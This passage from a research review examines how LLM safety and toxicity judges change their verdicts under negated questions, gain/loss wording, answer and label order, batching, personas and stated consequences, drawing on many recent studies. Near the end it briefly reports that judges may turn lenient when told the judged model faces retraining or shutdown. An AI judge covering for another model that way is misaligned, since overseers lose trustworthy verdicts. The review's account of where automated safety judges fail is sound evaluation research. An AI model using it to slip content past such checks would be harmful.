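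The table covers eight of the judges. The jailbreak and toxicity columns give the percentage of items on which a judge contradicted itself by answering both questions the same way. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, divide the contradictions from all four tasks into double "yes" and double "no" answers.

| Judge | Jailbreak | Toxicity | "Yes" to both, all tasks | "No" to both, all tasks |
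|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.5 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.7 | 70.9 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.0 | 44.9 | 11.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.1 | 34.2 | 31.9 | 31.5 |

GPT-5 contradicted itself on 32 of the 300 jailbreak replies (10.67%) and on 2.1% of the texts in the toxicity task. Small models did far worse, and Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on four in five jailbreak replies. A judge answering at random would contradict itself half the time. A rate above that means the judge repeats one answer whatever the question or overlooks the negation.

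Both seem to have happened. Hwang and colleagues read the output of Qwen 2.5 3B and found that it often defaulted to "no". Qwen 2.5 14B was fairly consistent on jailbreak replies but contradicted itself on 70.9% of the texts in the toxicity task. Its overall balance of "yes" and "no" answers implies that at least 10% of the texts got two "yes" answers and at least 34% got two "no" answers, so the contradictions went both ways. A judge that read "non-toxic" as "toxic" would produce this mixture, since it would answer "yes" twice for toxic texts and "no" twice for harmless ones.

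Whether the models lean towards yes or no differs by company. A perfectly consistent judge says yes to exactly half of the questions. All four Llama models said yes more often than that, by 0.2 to 2.4 pp, and all four OpenAI models less often, by 0.6 to 1.4 pp. The Qwen models ranged from 18.2 pp below half to 2.2 pp above it. Most of these differences look small because they include the consistent answers, which are half yes and half no. The lean is strong among the contradictions alone. About four in five of GPT-5's contradictions were "no" to both questions, and about four in five of Llama 3.3 70B's were "yes" to both.

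Hwang and colleagues measured random variation in one judge, GPT-5-mini, by giving it each prompt three times. Its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with an average of 5.69% when the polarity changed, so chance explains little of the change in GPT-5-mini's verdicts. The other 13 judges were not tested this way, and the small ones may well be noisier.

### Two thresholds on one scale

Contradictions of this kind can arise without any noise, if a judge applies a different threshold to each question. Suppose that it says yes to "is it toxic?" when the assessed toxicity x is above t₁, and yes to "is it non-toxic?" when x is below t₂. If the two thresholds coincide, the judge never contradicts itself. If t₂ is lower than t₁, every item between them gets a double "no", because it is too mild for "toxic" and too rough for "non-toxic". If t₂ is higher, the items in between get a double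 "yes". With F(t) as the share of items whose x is below t, the share of contradictions is

|F(t₁) − F(t₂)|

If t₁ is 1.0 and t₂ is 0.5 in the earlier invented example, with means of 0 and 1.5, the judge's two answers contradict each other on 15.0% of an even mix of toxic and non-toxic items. If a "no" to the second question counts as a toxic label, the first question marks 42.5% of items as toxic and the second marks 57.5%. d-prime is 1.5 for both questions, while c falls from 0.25 to −0.25. A moderation service that removes whatever the judge labels toxic would leave the items between t₂ and t₁ online, while a service that publishes only what the judge labels non-toxic would hold them back.

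A gap like this is not necessarily an error. Most people would call some emails neither rude nor polite, and a judge may take "non-toxic" to mean that a text contains nothing objectionable. That reading would fit Rotstein and Winter's account of adjectives that describe the lack of something.

A general tendency to answer "no" can produce the same total. Each item should get one "yes" across its two questions, so a judge with one threshold that automatically answers "no" to 15% of questions, whatever their subject, will also answer "no" twice for 15% of items. These double "no" answers would be as common for flagrant insults as for mild ones, whereas two thresholds half a point apart never cause a contradiction about a flagrant insult. The automatic "no" should also appear in answers to questions unrelated to harm.

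In a milder version of this tendency, a judge might require more evidence before it says yes to any question. That would raise t₁ and lower t₂, just as in the two-threshold account, so no single pair of questions could distinguish this from the two-threshold account.

The company patterns are better explained by a general lean toward "yes" or "no" than by a gap in meaning between two particular words, since "toxic" and "non-toxic" mean the same thing whichever judge reads them. But the lean does not explain everything. After Hwang and colleagues subtracted each model's overall tendency, the toxicity and grammar tasks still drew more "yes" answers and the jailbreak and truthfulness tasks more "no" answers. The jailbreak questions are also not exact opposites, because "avoid" can imply some effort to hold back. If a rambling reply happens to contain no guidance, it is not obvious that it avoided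 giving any.

Two of GPT-5's contradictions in the jailbreak task are hard to reconcile with the threshold account. GPT-5 answered "yes" to both questions about a reply that described a video game glorifying violence against civilians, and "no" to both about a reply that suggested setting up a fake charity. Fixed thresholds for the same pair of questions can produce one of these patterns but not both, so at least one case needs another explanation, such as noise or a changed assessment. GPT-5's stated reasons suggest a changed assessment. When asked whether the charity reply provided guidance, it called the reply too vague to count, but when asked whether the reply avoided giving guidance, it cited the reply's specific tactic. Hwang and colleagues read such reasons as justifications made up after the fact, in which case they reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

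### The same odds as a gain or as a loss

The description of the risk can also change while the question stays the same. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman showed that people tend to choose a sure option when told how many lives it will save, and to gamble when told how many lives it will lose.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, looked for a related effect in advice from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 240 scenarios from health care, finance, education and careers, and law. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A neutral version states the estimated probability of a positive outcome. They presented each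 scenario with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to whether the person should go ahead, and the study calls this recommendation a category. It is advice rather than a risk label, although a "no" comes close to saying that the plan is too risky. The models also scored the plan's risk from 1 to 5, which is closer to a risk label, but they did so without being told what the numbers meant.

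The category differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups, or 32.41% (95% CI 30.5 to 34.4). A group is one model's answers to one scenario at one probability, and it is complete if the model gave a valid answer to all three versions. The category switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups, or 0.63%.

Reversals are rare, but the advice still changes with the wording. If the answers run from "yes" through "uncertain" to "no" as assessed risk rises, a modest shift in assessed risk can move an answer to the next category, while a reversal requires a shift across the whole "uncertain" range. The changes fit this explanation. Between the gain wording and the loss wording, the answer went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. These two kinds of change, both towards caution, make up 92% of the total.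 Zhang and colleagues describe the main effect as a change in whether the model commits to a recommendation. That is true of the individual cases, but more answers moved from "uncertain" to "no" than from "yes" to "uncertain".

Risk scores averaged 0.285 points higher under the loss wording and were higher for all seven models, which suggests that the wording changed the models' assessment of risk and not just their thresholds. However, the required format put the recommendation before the score, so a model may have chosen a score to match the advice it had just given. Ratings from three people who did not know which wording was used give some independent support for a change in assessment. They rated how risky each response made the plan look across 140 pairs of responses, and the averages were 3.24 for the gain wording and 3.51 for the loss wording.

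The shift in risk scores shrank as the chance of a good outcome rose, from 0.535 at 20% to 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. If the models added a fixed amount of risk whenever they read a loss, the shift would be the same at every probability, at least if the scores stayed away from the ends of the scale. The loss wording also raised the models' stated confidence by 0.79 points at 20% but lowered it by 0.14 points at 80%. Models seem to settle on a firm "no" when they read that there is an "80% chance that it will not" work, while many stay undecided when they read that there is a "20% chance that it will".

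### How much of the framing effect survives a warning?

Zhang and colleagues also measured a noise floor, using three of the models, 32 scenarios and more conversational prompts. The category changed in 7.12% of comparisons when a model answered the identical prompt again, and in 34.32% when the wording changed from gain to loss. The difference, roughly 27 percentage points, is attributable to the change in wording.

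They tried two remedies on the same scenarios. One was an instruction to identify both probabilities first and base the advice on them rather than on positive or negative phrasing. It reduced category changes from 34.20% to 22.83%, still three times the noise floor. The answer format may have made the instruction less effective, because it asked for the recommendation first and the reasoning last, so a model that did no hidden thinking could not work out the probabilities before making its recommendation.

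The other remedy, called probability canonicalization, replaced both versions with one sentence that states the chance of success and the chance of failure. Category changes fell to 6.68%. Because the model then receives the same prompt twice, this figure measures only noise in its answers, not its sensitivity to framing. The remedy works by removing the difference from the input, so only a system that can find and rewrite the probabilities in users' text can use it. It also does not show which of the two original answers was better.

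### Loss wording does not always mean caution

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses the classic form of the problem, in which 600 people, dollars in a fund or other units are at risk. The safe option keeps a third for certain, and the risky option keeps either all or none. Six models, none in a reasoning mode, chose between the options 30 times for each version of each scenario.

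When the prompt contained only the scenario, every model chose the safe option less often under the loss wording than under the gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording.

Loss wording therefore made these models more willing to take risks, but it made the models in the advice study more cautious. The two results are compatible. In the advice scenarios, only the outcome of the proposed action is described as a loss, which makes the action look worse. In the classic problem, the sure option is also described as a loss ("400 people will die for certain"), and the gamble offers the only chance of avoiding it. Whether a risk label rises or falls would likewise depend on which part of the situation is described as a loss, so a developer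 could not correct for the effect by making the judge more lenient whenever a prompt mentions losses.

Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four information cards about the options before choosing. With two cards, the gap was smaller for every model. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 11, then to 4 with four cards. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the cards pushed models towards the safe option, rather than because wording had less effect. The gap without cards also varied across the original wording and two paraphrases, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

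They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly because of a finding in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026). In choices between pairs of gambles, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were largely insensitive to gain or loss wording and to the order of the options, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were sensitive to both. Pairs of open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning differed in the same way, which suggests that the training caused the difference.

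A reasoning model does not necessarily give steady risk labels. In the advice study, the category changed in 33.4% of groups for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the average for all seven models. Differences between the tasks could explain why these results differ from those for the gambles. The gambles state every payoff and probability, so a model can calculate the expected payoff and ignore the wording, and the reasoning models' choices closely matched that calculation. No such calculation can determine whether to invest in a friend's startup or whether a text is harmful enough to count as unsafe. Ge and colleagues also used only three basic pairs of gambles.

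### The order of answers, labels and questions

Judges often compare two answers and say which is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judges 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and other safety topics, then swapped the order within each pair. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, the swap changed how often one model's answers were called safer by 29 points. The change was 23 points with GPT-4o mini and 15 with GPT-4o, and all three judges favoured the second answer. Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18 points, and the order made little difference for two other judges.

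Repeated runs changed 3.1% to 5.7% of the verdicts for three of the judges and almost none for the rest, so noise does not explain shifts of this size. Position also mattered less when the judges compared an answer with an exact copy of itself, and GPT-4o showed no preference in that case. Judges seem to prefer one position when the two answers differ. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

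When a judge compares two answers, its threshold is how much safer the second must be for the judge to pick it. A preference for the first or second position shifts that threshold, which should matter mainly when the two answers are about equally safe. Such a preference does not show that the judge would label either answer differently if it saw that answer alone.

The order in which the prompt lists the labels could matter for a judge that labels one text at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on the sentiment of film reviews in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* Ten recent models rated 200 sentences on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and then on the reversed scale. At temperature 0, the share of ratings that changed in meaning ranged from 8.5% (GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick).

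Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0.7 showed how often ratings changed by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its rating on repetition but changed 10.5% of ratings when the scale was reversed. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% on repetition and 21% on reversal, a difference that could be due to chance. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale clearly changed more ratings than repeating the prompt did.

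Moving the worked examples within the prompt had a larger effect for some models. Wang and colleagues put 25 labelled examples before the sentence, after it, or half on each side, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its rating of 61.5% of sentences in at least one arrangement. They used datasets on hate speech and offensive language only in tests of smaller models, and they report those results as averages that include sentiment tasks. In those tests, cutting the categories from five to two lowered the flip rate for a reversed label order by 17 points. A plain "safe" or "unsafe" label may therefore be less sensitive to label order than a five-point severity scale, but the averages don't show whether this holds for harm labels.

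Judges also often answer several questions about the same text in one prompt, so earlier questions can affect later answers. The evidence comes from judgments of quality, not safety. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced mixture of orders when judges scored answers against a rubric. Switching between the two changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias.

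*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate prompt with judging all of them together. When the small judge Qwen2.5-3B saw all the criteria at once, it marked more of them as met, both when the answer met them and when it didn't. This is consistent with a lower threshold, but accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, so the judge may also have become somewhat worse at telling met criteria from unmet ones. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

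### Other items in the same prompt

To save money, developers sometimes put many items into one prompt and have a judge model label them in turn. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether an item's label then depends on its neighbours. One of their three tasks was to judge harm in social-media comments. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters labelled 2,000 comments in random batches of 25, then labelled the same comments again in new random batches.

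Putting items in new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harm and on a second task, grading short answers. This was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the largest change from any comparison condition, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions. The models still separated the classes in the human labels about as well as when they judged items one at a time, with the area under the ROC curve (hits against false alarms) differing by between −0.033 and +0.010.

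How can so many labels change when the judge separates harmful from harmless items nearly as well as before? Xie and Alanwar answer with a threshold model. An item's assessed harm varies with its context, and the label flips when this carries it across a fixed threshold. Let D be the share of the total variance in assessed harm that comes from the context. If the threshold lies at the median, two contexts give different labels with probability

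arccos(1 − D) / π

For small D, the share of labels that flip grows with the square root of D. A context that contributes 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of labels, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. In the invented example, a context effect of 10% would lower the area under the curve only from 0.86 to 0.84, but about 14% of the labels would differ between two batches.

Two random batches are interchangeable, so flips in the two directions should balance out, and this is not a threshold shift. The context acts more like noise, except that its effect repeats whenever the prompt repeats. A researcher who measured the noise floor by sending the same batch twice would find almost no flips and miss the effect.

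Comparing batches with single items is different, because batching can shift the labels in one direction. Labels from a random batch differed from the single-item labels on 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions. The majority label over fifteen random batches still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%, so most of the disagreement does not average out. These rates do not show whether batching made the judges stricter, laxer, or stricter on some items and laxer on others. Xie and Alanwar cite one directional result, by Matter and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches.

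Much of the effect comes from the order of the items. When an item kept its place but its neighbours were reordered, about 11% of decisions on harm and grading changed. Only 4.0% changed for items in first place, which the judge labels before any others. Earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts both contribute. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the verdicts a model had already written with verdicts from another batch, 7% to 23% of its later decisions changed. Replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Taking the majority label across nine orders of the same batch still left 52% to 60% of the flips between batches, because reordering doesn't change which items share the prompt.

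How often labels change also depends on the items being labelled. In the third task, giving reviews star ratings, putting the reviews in new batches changed the models' written ratings for 16% to 21% of them, but only 2.9% to 3.9% crossed the threshold that decided the label. The models' ratings closely matched the true ones in this task, and few reviews were near the threshold. Harm in comments is more ambiguous, so the same kind of change flips more labels.

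An earlier verdict might influence the next one by contrast. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% CI 3.9 to 8.9). Part of this gap could arise simply because, after a good proposal, the remaining 29 include one fewer good one. This alone can produce a gap of up to 3.4 points. The lower bound of the interval is just above that figure, so the previous verdict probably has some effect, at least when the task is to accept or reject proposals.

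## Does the label depend on the persona given to the model?

A persona is an identity or role that the instructions tell the model to adopt, as in "You are a retired teacher" or "You are a content moderator". Studies from 2024 to 2026 found that personas change some labels for hateful or offensive text, by amounts that differ greatly between models. Some of these changes look as if the model is applying a stricter or laxer threshold. But when larger models receive political personas, the direction of the change depends on who the text attacks, which a change in threshold can't explain.

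### Standing in for a person and doing a job

A researcher who wants to know how older readers would react to a joke may ask a model to answer as a 65-year-old. The persona then represents a group of people, and a changed label can be correct because people differ in what offends them. The right test is whether the model's labels match those given by people in that group.

A developer may instead give the model a professional persona, such as an experienced safety reviewer, and supply a definition of harm. The persona changes neither the text nor the definition. Two reviewers who apply the same definition to the same text should agree, so the label should not change with the job title.

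Prompts can mix the two uses. One prompt in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) defines hate speech as language that attacks or demeans people for attributes such as race or religion, then adds a human rater's personal background. Under the definition, the correct label is the same whoever reads the text, but the background suggests that the model should answer as that rater would. If the label changes with the background, it is hard to call the change either a success or a mistake.

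### Two studies from 2024

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The personas covered categories such as race, gender, religion, ideology and occupation, and some were political figures. For comparison, they ran each model with no persona and with 30 control personas, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Differences in ratings among the control personas show the effect of wording alone.

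Seven models each rated 626 tweets from 1 to 5, once for offensiveness and once for racism. Personas changed the ratings in all seven, and the ratings varied more across the ordinary personas than across the control personas. Ratings under the bland control personas were mostly close to those without a persona, but GPT-3.5 rated the tweets as more racist under them. GPT-3.5 also gave much lower ratings for both offensiveness and racism with the comedian persona than with any other.

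The tweets came from a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, in which 184 people rated them and answered questionnaires about their attitudes. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave the personas the same questionnaires. In every model except the smallest, the links between attitudes and ratings resembled the human ones more than chance would produce. People who held more racist beliefs rated tweets attacking Black people as less offensive and tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The personas' attitudes, however, generally had similar links to their ratings of both kinds of tweet, more as if each persona applied a single threshold to all tweets.

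*Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) took its personas from Persona Hub. The creators of that collection showed web texts to language models and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. The answers are short descriptions, such as a retiree in Auckland who holds Sunday barbecues or a project manager who doubts the value of a software technique. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, labelled 571 posts as toxic or not toxic under 1,000 of these personas, and another 1,000 times without a persona.

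Agreement with the human majority varied much more across personas than across runs without a persona. Fröhling and colleagues then picked 30 personas with high, middling or low agreement and ran each another 30 times. The personas' ranking by agreement stayed almost exactly the same, so their effects were larger than the random variation between runs. But agreement with the majority doesn't show which way the labels moved, since a very strict persona and a very lax one can both have low agreement.

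The study tested whether some known differences between groups of people reappeared in the personas' labels. It did not directly compare how much labels vary among personas and among people. The researchers inserted "black" or "conservative" into neutral persona descriptions, and the models rated posts from 1 to 5. Qwen rated posts attacking Black people at 4.69 on average with Black personas and 4.61 with conservative ones. For posts in African-American English, the averages were 3.39 and 3.43. Both differences are in the direction expected from research on human raters, but only the effects on posts attacking Black people were statistically significant. Mistral's ratings of those posts differed in the opposite direction, averaging 4.51 with Black personas and 4.58 with conservative ones.

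Differences on single posts were sometimes much larger. Qwen's toxicity rating for a greeting containing a reclaimed slur was 2.31 points lower with Black personas than with conservative ones. A higher threshold for toxicity would have lowered the ratings of other posts too, so the persona probably changed how the model interpreted the word.

### Do newer models still respond to personas?

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B on 500 social-media posts. The models labelled each post normal, offensive or hate speech under 21 personas, each defined by one attribute, such as "Muslim" or "15-year-old". The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among personas that differed in the same attribute.

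For GPT-OSS, alpha was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every attribute. For Mistral, it was between 0.83 and 0.89, except for political views, where it fell to 0.57. Qwen3's labels were much less consistent, with alpha between 0.52 and 0.66, though some of that disagreement could be noise because the models ran at their default settings. The finding that personas change labels still holds, but GPT-OSS and Mistral gave fairly similar labels under most personas. None of the studies in this section covers the strongest models of late 2026.

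All three models exaggerated the severity of the posts on average, with or without a persona. Among posts that human raters considered merely offensive, GPT-OSS labelled more than half as hate speech under almost every persona. The models also exaggerated less under the personas with the smallest errors, such as "male", "white" and "right-wing".

Yang and colleagues found that personas were generally not most helpful on posts about their own group. GPT-OSS made its smallest errors overall when given the persona of a Black person, and this persona also produced the smallest errors on posts about gender, posts about race and posts with no target. With this persona, the model's average error fell from 0.83 to 0.71 label steps on posts with no target, and from 0.54 to 0.49 on posts about race. A higher threshold for "offensive" would produce this pattern, since most posts with no target are harmless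 and the model's usual mistake is to flag them.

The persona can also change how a model defines hate speech in its written reasoning. One post remarked that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. GPT-OSS labelled it normal when given a right-wing persona, offensive with a left-wing persona or one without formal education, and hate speech with a highly educated persona. With the highly educated persona, the model reasoned that hate speech might include anything that degrades a racial group, while with other personas it looked for explicit hatred or a call to violence. If this reasoning reflects how the model reached its label, the persona changed its definition of hate speech rather than its threshold for applying that definition.

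*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) found that a persona's political position made little difference to the model's labels. IDEFICS-3, a model that reads both images and text, judged whether memes were harmful under 60 personas from the four corners of the political compass, which has an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. On one set of memes, agreement (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between those from different corners. On a second set, the averages were 0.817 and 0.806.

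The researchers then selected 40 personas from the economic extremes and stated their politics explicitly. On the first set of memes, agreement between left-wing and right-wing personas was 0.875, slightly below the 0.879 among left-wing personas and the 0.906 among right-wing ones. On the second set, agreement was 0.807 between the two sides and about 0.85 within each. Despite this high agreement, the two sides could still apply slightly different thresholds.

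### Do personas make a judge stricter across the board?

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, found the largest changes. They gave descriptions of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, a popular scheme with limited scientific support, to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked "Is this text hate speech?" without defining the term, and set the temperature to 0. Switching the type from ESFP to ENFP changed Qwen2.5-7B's label for 63% of 20,620 tweets that human raters had called hateful or offensive.

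These flips all went the same way. Under ESFP, the model always gave "yes" a higher score than "no", so it labelled every tweet hate speech. Under ENFP, the scores were spread around zero and leaned slightly towards "no". This looks like an extreme threshold shift, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern.

Yuan and colleagues also asked 293 people to label 20 texts and report their personality type. ESFP respondents labelled 67.5% of the texts hate speech, and ENFP respondents labelled more than 60%. These two groups hardly differed, so the model's 63-point gap does not reproduce a human difference. "Feeling" types were among the people who labelled most texts as hate speech, whereas the models leaned more towards "yes" under "thinking" types.

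A larger study allows a more direct test of the threshold explanation. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had each of six models answer a political questionnaire under 200,000 personas, then chose 100 extreme personas from each corner of the political compass. Three text-only models labelled 10,000 texts under these personas. The table compares the right-wing authoritarian corner with the left-wing libertarian one. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates using the formulas for d-prime and c.

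| Model and persona | Labelled hateful | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-authoritarian | 28.9% | 68.7% | 17.9% | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, left-libertarian | 31.3% | 72.0% | 20.0% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, right-authoritarian | 29.1% | 74.2% | 16.6% | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, left-libertarian | 32.5% | 79.6% | 19.4% | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, right-authoritarian | 31.5% | 73.8% | 19.7% | 1.49 | 0.11 |
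| Llama 3.1 70B, left-libertarian | 36.7% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 1.69 | −0.13 |

With left-libertarian personas, all three models caught more hateful texts and raised more false alarms. For Llama 8B, d-prime hardly changed, so its results fit a small threshold shift. For Llama 70B, false alarms rose from 19.7% to 23.7%. Under the formulas' assumption of equal spread, a threshold shift alone would have raised hits from 73.8% to about 78.0%. Hits rose to 83.5%, so either that assumption fails or the persona also changed how the model assessed the texts.

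Being left-wing was not enough to make a judge stricter. Qwen2.5 32B labelled the fewest texts hateful, 28.2%, under the left-wing authoritarian personas.

The published kappa values also allow a rough estimate of how individual labels flipped between personas. In Llama 70B, a right-authoritarian and a left-libertarian persona gave different labels to about 9% of texts, compared with about 6.5% for two right-authoritarian personas and about 4% for two left-libertarian ones. The net difference of 5.2 points between right-authoritarian and left-libertarian personas implies that nearly four in five flips were towards "hateful" under the left-libertarian persona. Most flips therefore fit a threshold shift, while the rest could come from noise, differences between individual personas or changed assessments.

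Civelli and colleagues also tested IDEFICS-3 on 458 memes. It labelled 10.1% of them hateful under right-authoritarian personas and 12.9% under left-libertarian ones, but agreement between personas from different corners of the political compass was again almost as high as between personas from the same corner. Their earlier study, which found almost no effect, may therefore have missed a small difference in strictness.

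### Does it matter who is under attack?

General hate speech has many targets, which could hide a persona's bias toward its own side. Civelli and colleagues therefore gave the text-only models 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human raters had classified all the posts as hateful. The table shows the percentage that each model labelled hateful under economically left-wing and right-wing personas.

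| Group under attack | Llama 8B, left / right | Qwen 32B, left / right | Llama 70B, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
| Communists | 65.0 / 43.0 | 51.1 / 39.0 | 68.8 / 55.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 / 41.5 | 49.8 / 44.4 | 64.9 / 49.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 63.1 / 75.9 |
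| Republicans | 51.2 / 40.6 | 45.1 / 51.4 | 55.5 / 68.0 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |

Llama 8B was stricter under left-wing personas whether the left or the right was under attack, as expected if those personas lower its threshold. But the gap tended to be larger for attacks on the left (13 to 22 points) than for attacks on the right (11 to 14). This may reflect slight partisanship, or more of the posts attacking the left may have been near the threshold.

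The larger models were stricter when a post attacked the persona's own side. Llama 70B labelled attacks on left-wingers hateful 20 percentage points more often under left-wing personas than under right-wing ones, and attacks on right-wingers 13 points less often. A threshold shift alone would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the political persona must have changed how harmful these models rated an attack on each group, or what they counted as hate speech.

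Because every post was hateful, the study gives no false-alarm rate for this task. A left-wing persona might help the model recognise real attacks on the left, or it might make the model label any criticism of the left as hateful. Telling these apart would require testing the model on harmless political posts too.

When a persona represents a real group, its effect on a model's ratings can be compared with how that group's own ratings differ from the average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) made this comparison for 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that included rating the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments. On a five-point scale, Black raters gave ratings 0.21 points above the overall human average. A Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, by 0.32 points.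 Women's ratings were practically the same as the overall average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.16 points.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile activates a stereotype about how easily a group takes offence. They say that ratings from instruction-tuned models rose for every group, but their averages fell slightly for the profiles of a man (by 0.02 points) and a white person (by 0.10). The more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the further the ratings moved from those of the group it named (r = −0.93). A general rise in the ratings therefore explains most of the loss of accuracy, whichever group the profile names.

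One of the paper's examples suggests that the comments don't always keep the same order of offensiveness when the profile changes, which averages like these do not show. Without a profile, Llama 70B gave a 52% probability to the second-highest rating for a comment that swore about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. With the profile of a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all", although that profile raised ratings on average across the models. Of the four women who rated the comment, two chose the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest.

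### Professional roles

Expert personas made little difference in Zhang's experiment, where the judge labelled 11.4% of replies harmful with an expert persona and 12.9% without one. *SLMJury* (2026) tested assigned roles on a different kind of verdict, whether an answer is correct. The roles had little effect on stronger judges but more on weaker ones. When the small model Phi-4-mini could reason at length, a "strict" role cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% because the model began to reject correct answers. With very short outputs, a "lenient" role led a weak judge to accept wrong answers. The lenient role also changed the grading standard by telling the judge to forgive errors and award partial credit, so a label that changes under such a role may show that the judge followed its instructions.

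An expert persona can also affect how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and that long persona descriptions lowered it more than short ones. In the same study, a "Safety Monitor" persona made models refuse more attempts to obtain forbidden help. The models may have become better at recognizing these attempts, or they may have had a lower threshold for refusing.

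## Do stated consequences change the verdict?

A stakes statement tells the model the consequences of its verdict, for example that someone could die if it misses a threat. It doesn't change the text being assessed, but unlike a reordered question, it can be a good reason to change the label. Models respond when told the consequences of errors. Some adjust their threshold, as they should, and some also change their assessment of the risk. Weaker evidence suggests that model judges become lenient when told that the model that wrote the text faces retraining or shutdown.

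### The threshold that minimises costs

Suppose a judge thinks that an item is harmful with probability p. If it labels the item unsafe, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FA. If it labels the item safe, it misses a harm with probability p, at a cost of C_M. "Unsafe" has the lower expected cost when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

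The judge should flag an item when p exceeds 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, or when p exceeds 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

In the earlier invented example, with an even mix of harmful and harmless items, this change in consequences lowers the best threshold from 0.75 to −0.72. The judge then catches 98.7% of harmful items but also flags 76.3% of harmless ones. Even so, the average loss per item falls from 1.13 to 0.44 times the loss from a false alarm. If only one item in ten were harmful and the consequences stayed the same, the best threshold would return to 0.75, because the judge would need stronger evidence to reach a 10% probability of harm.

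### Do models follow stated costs?

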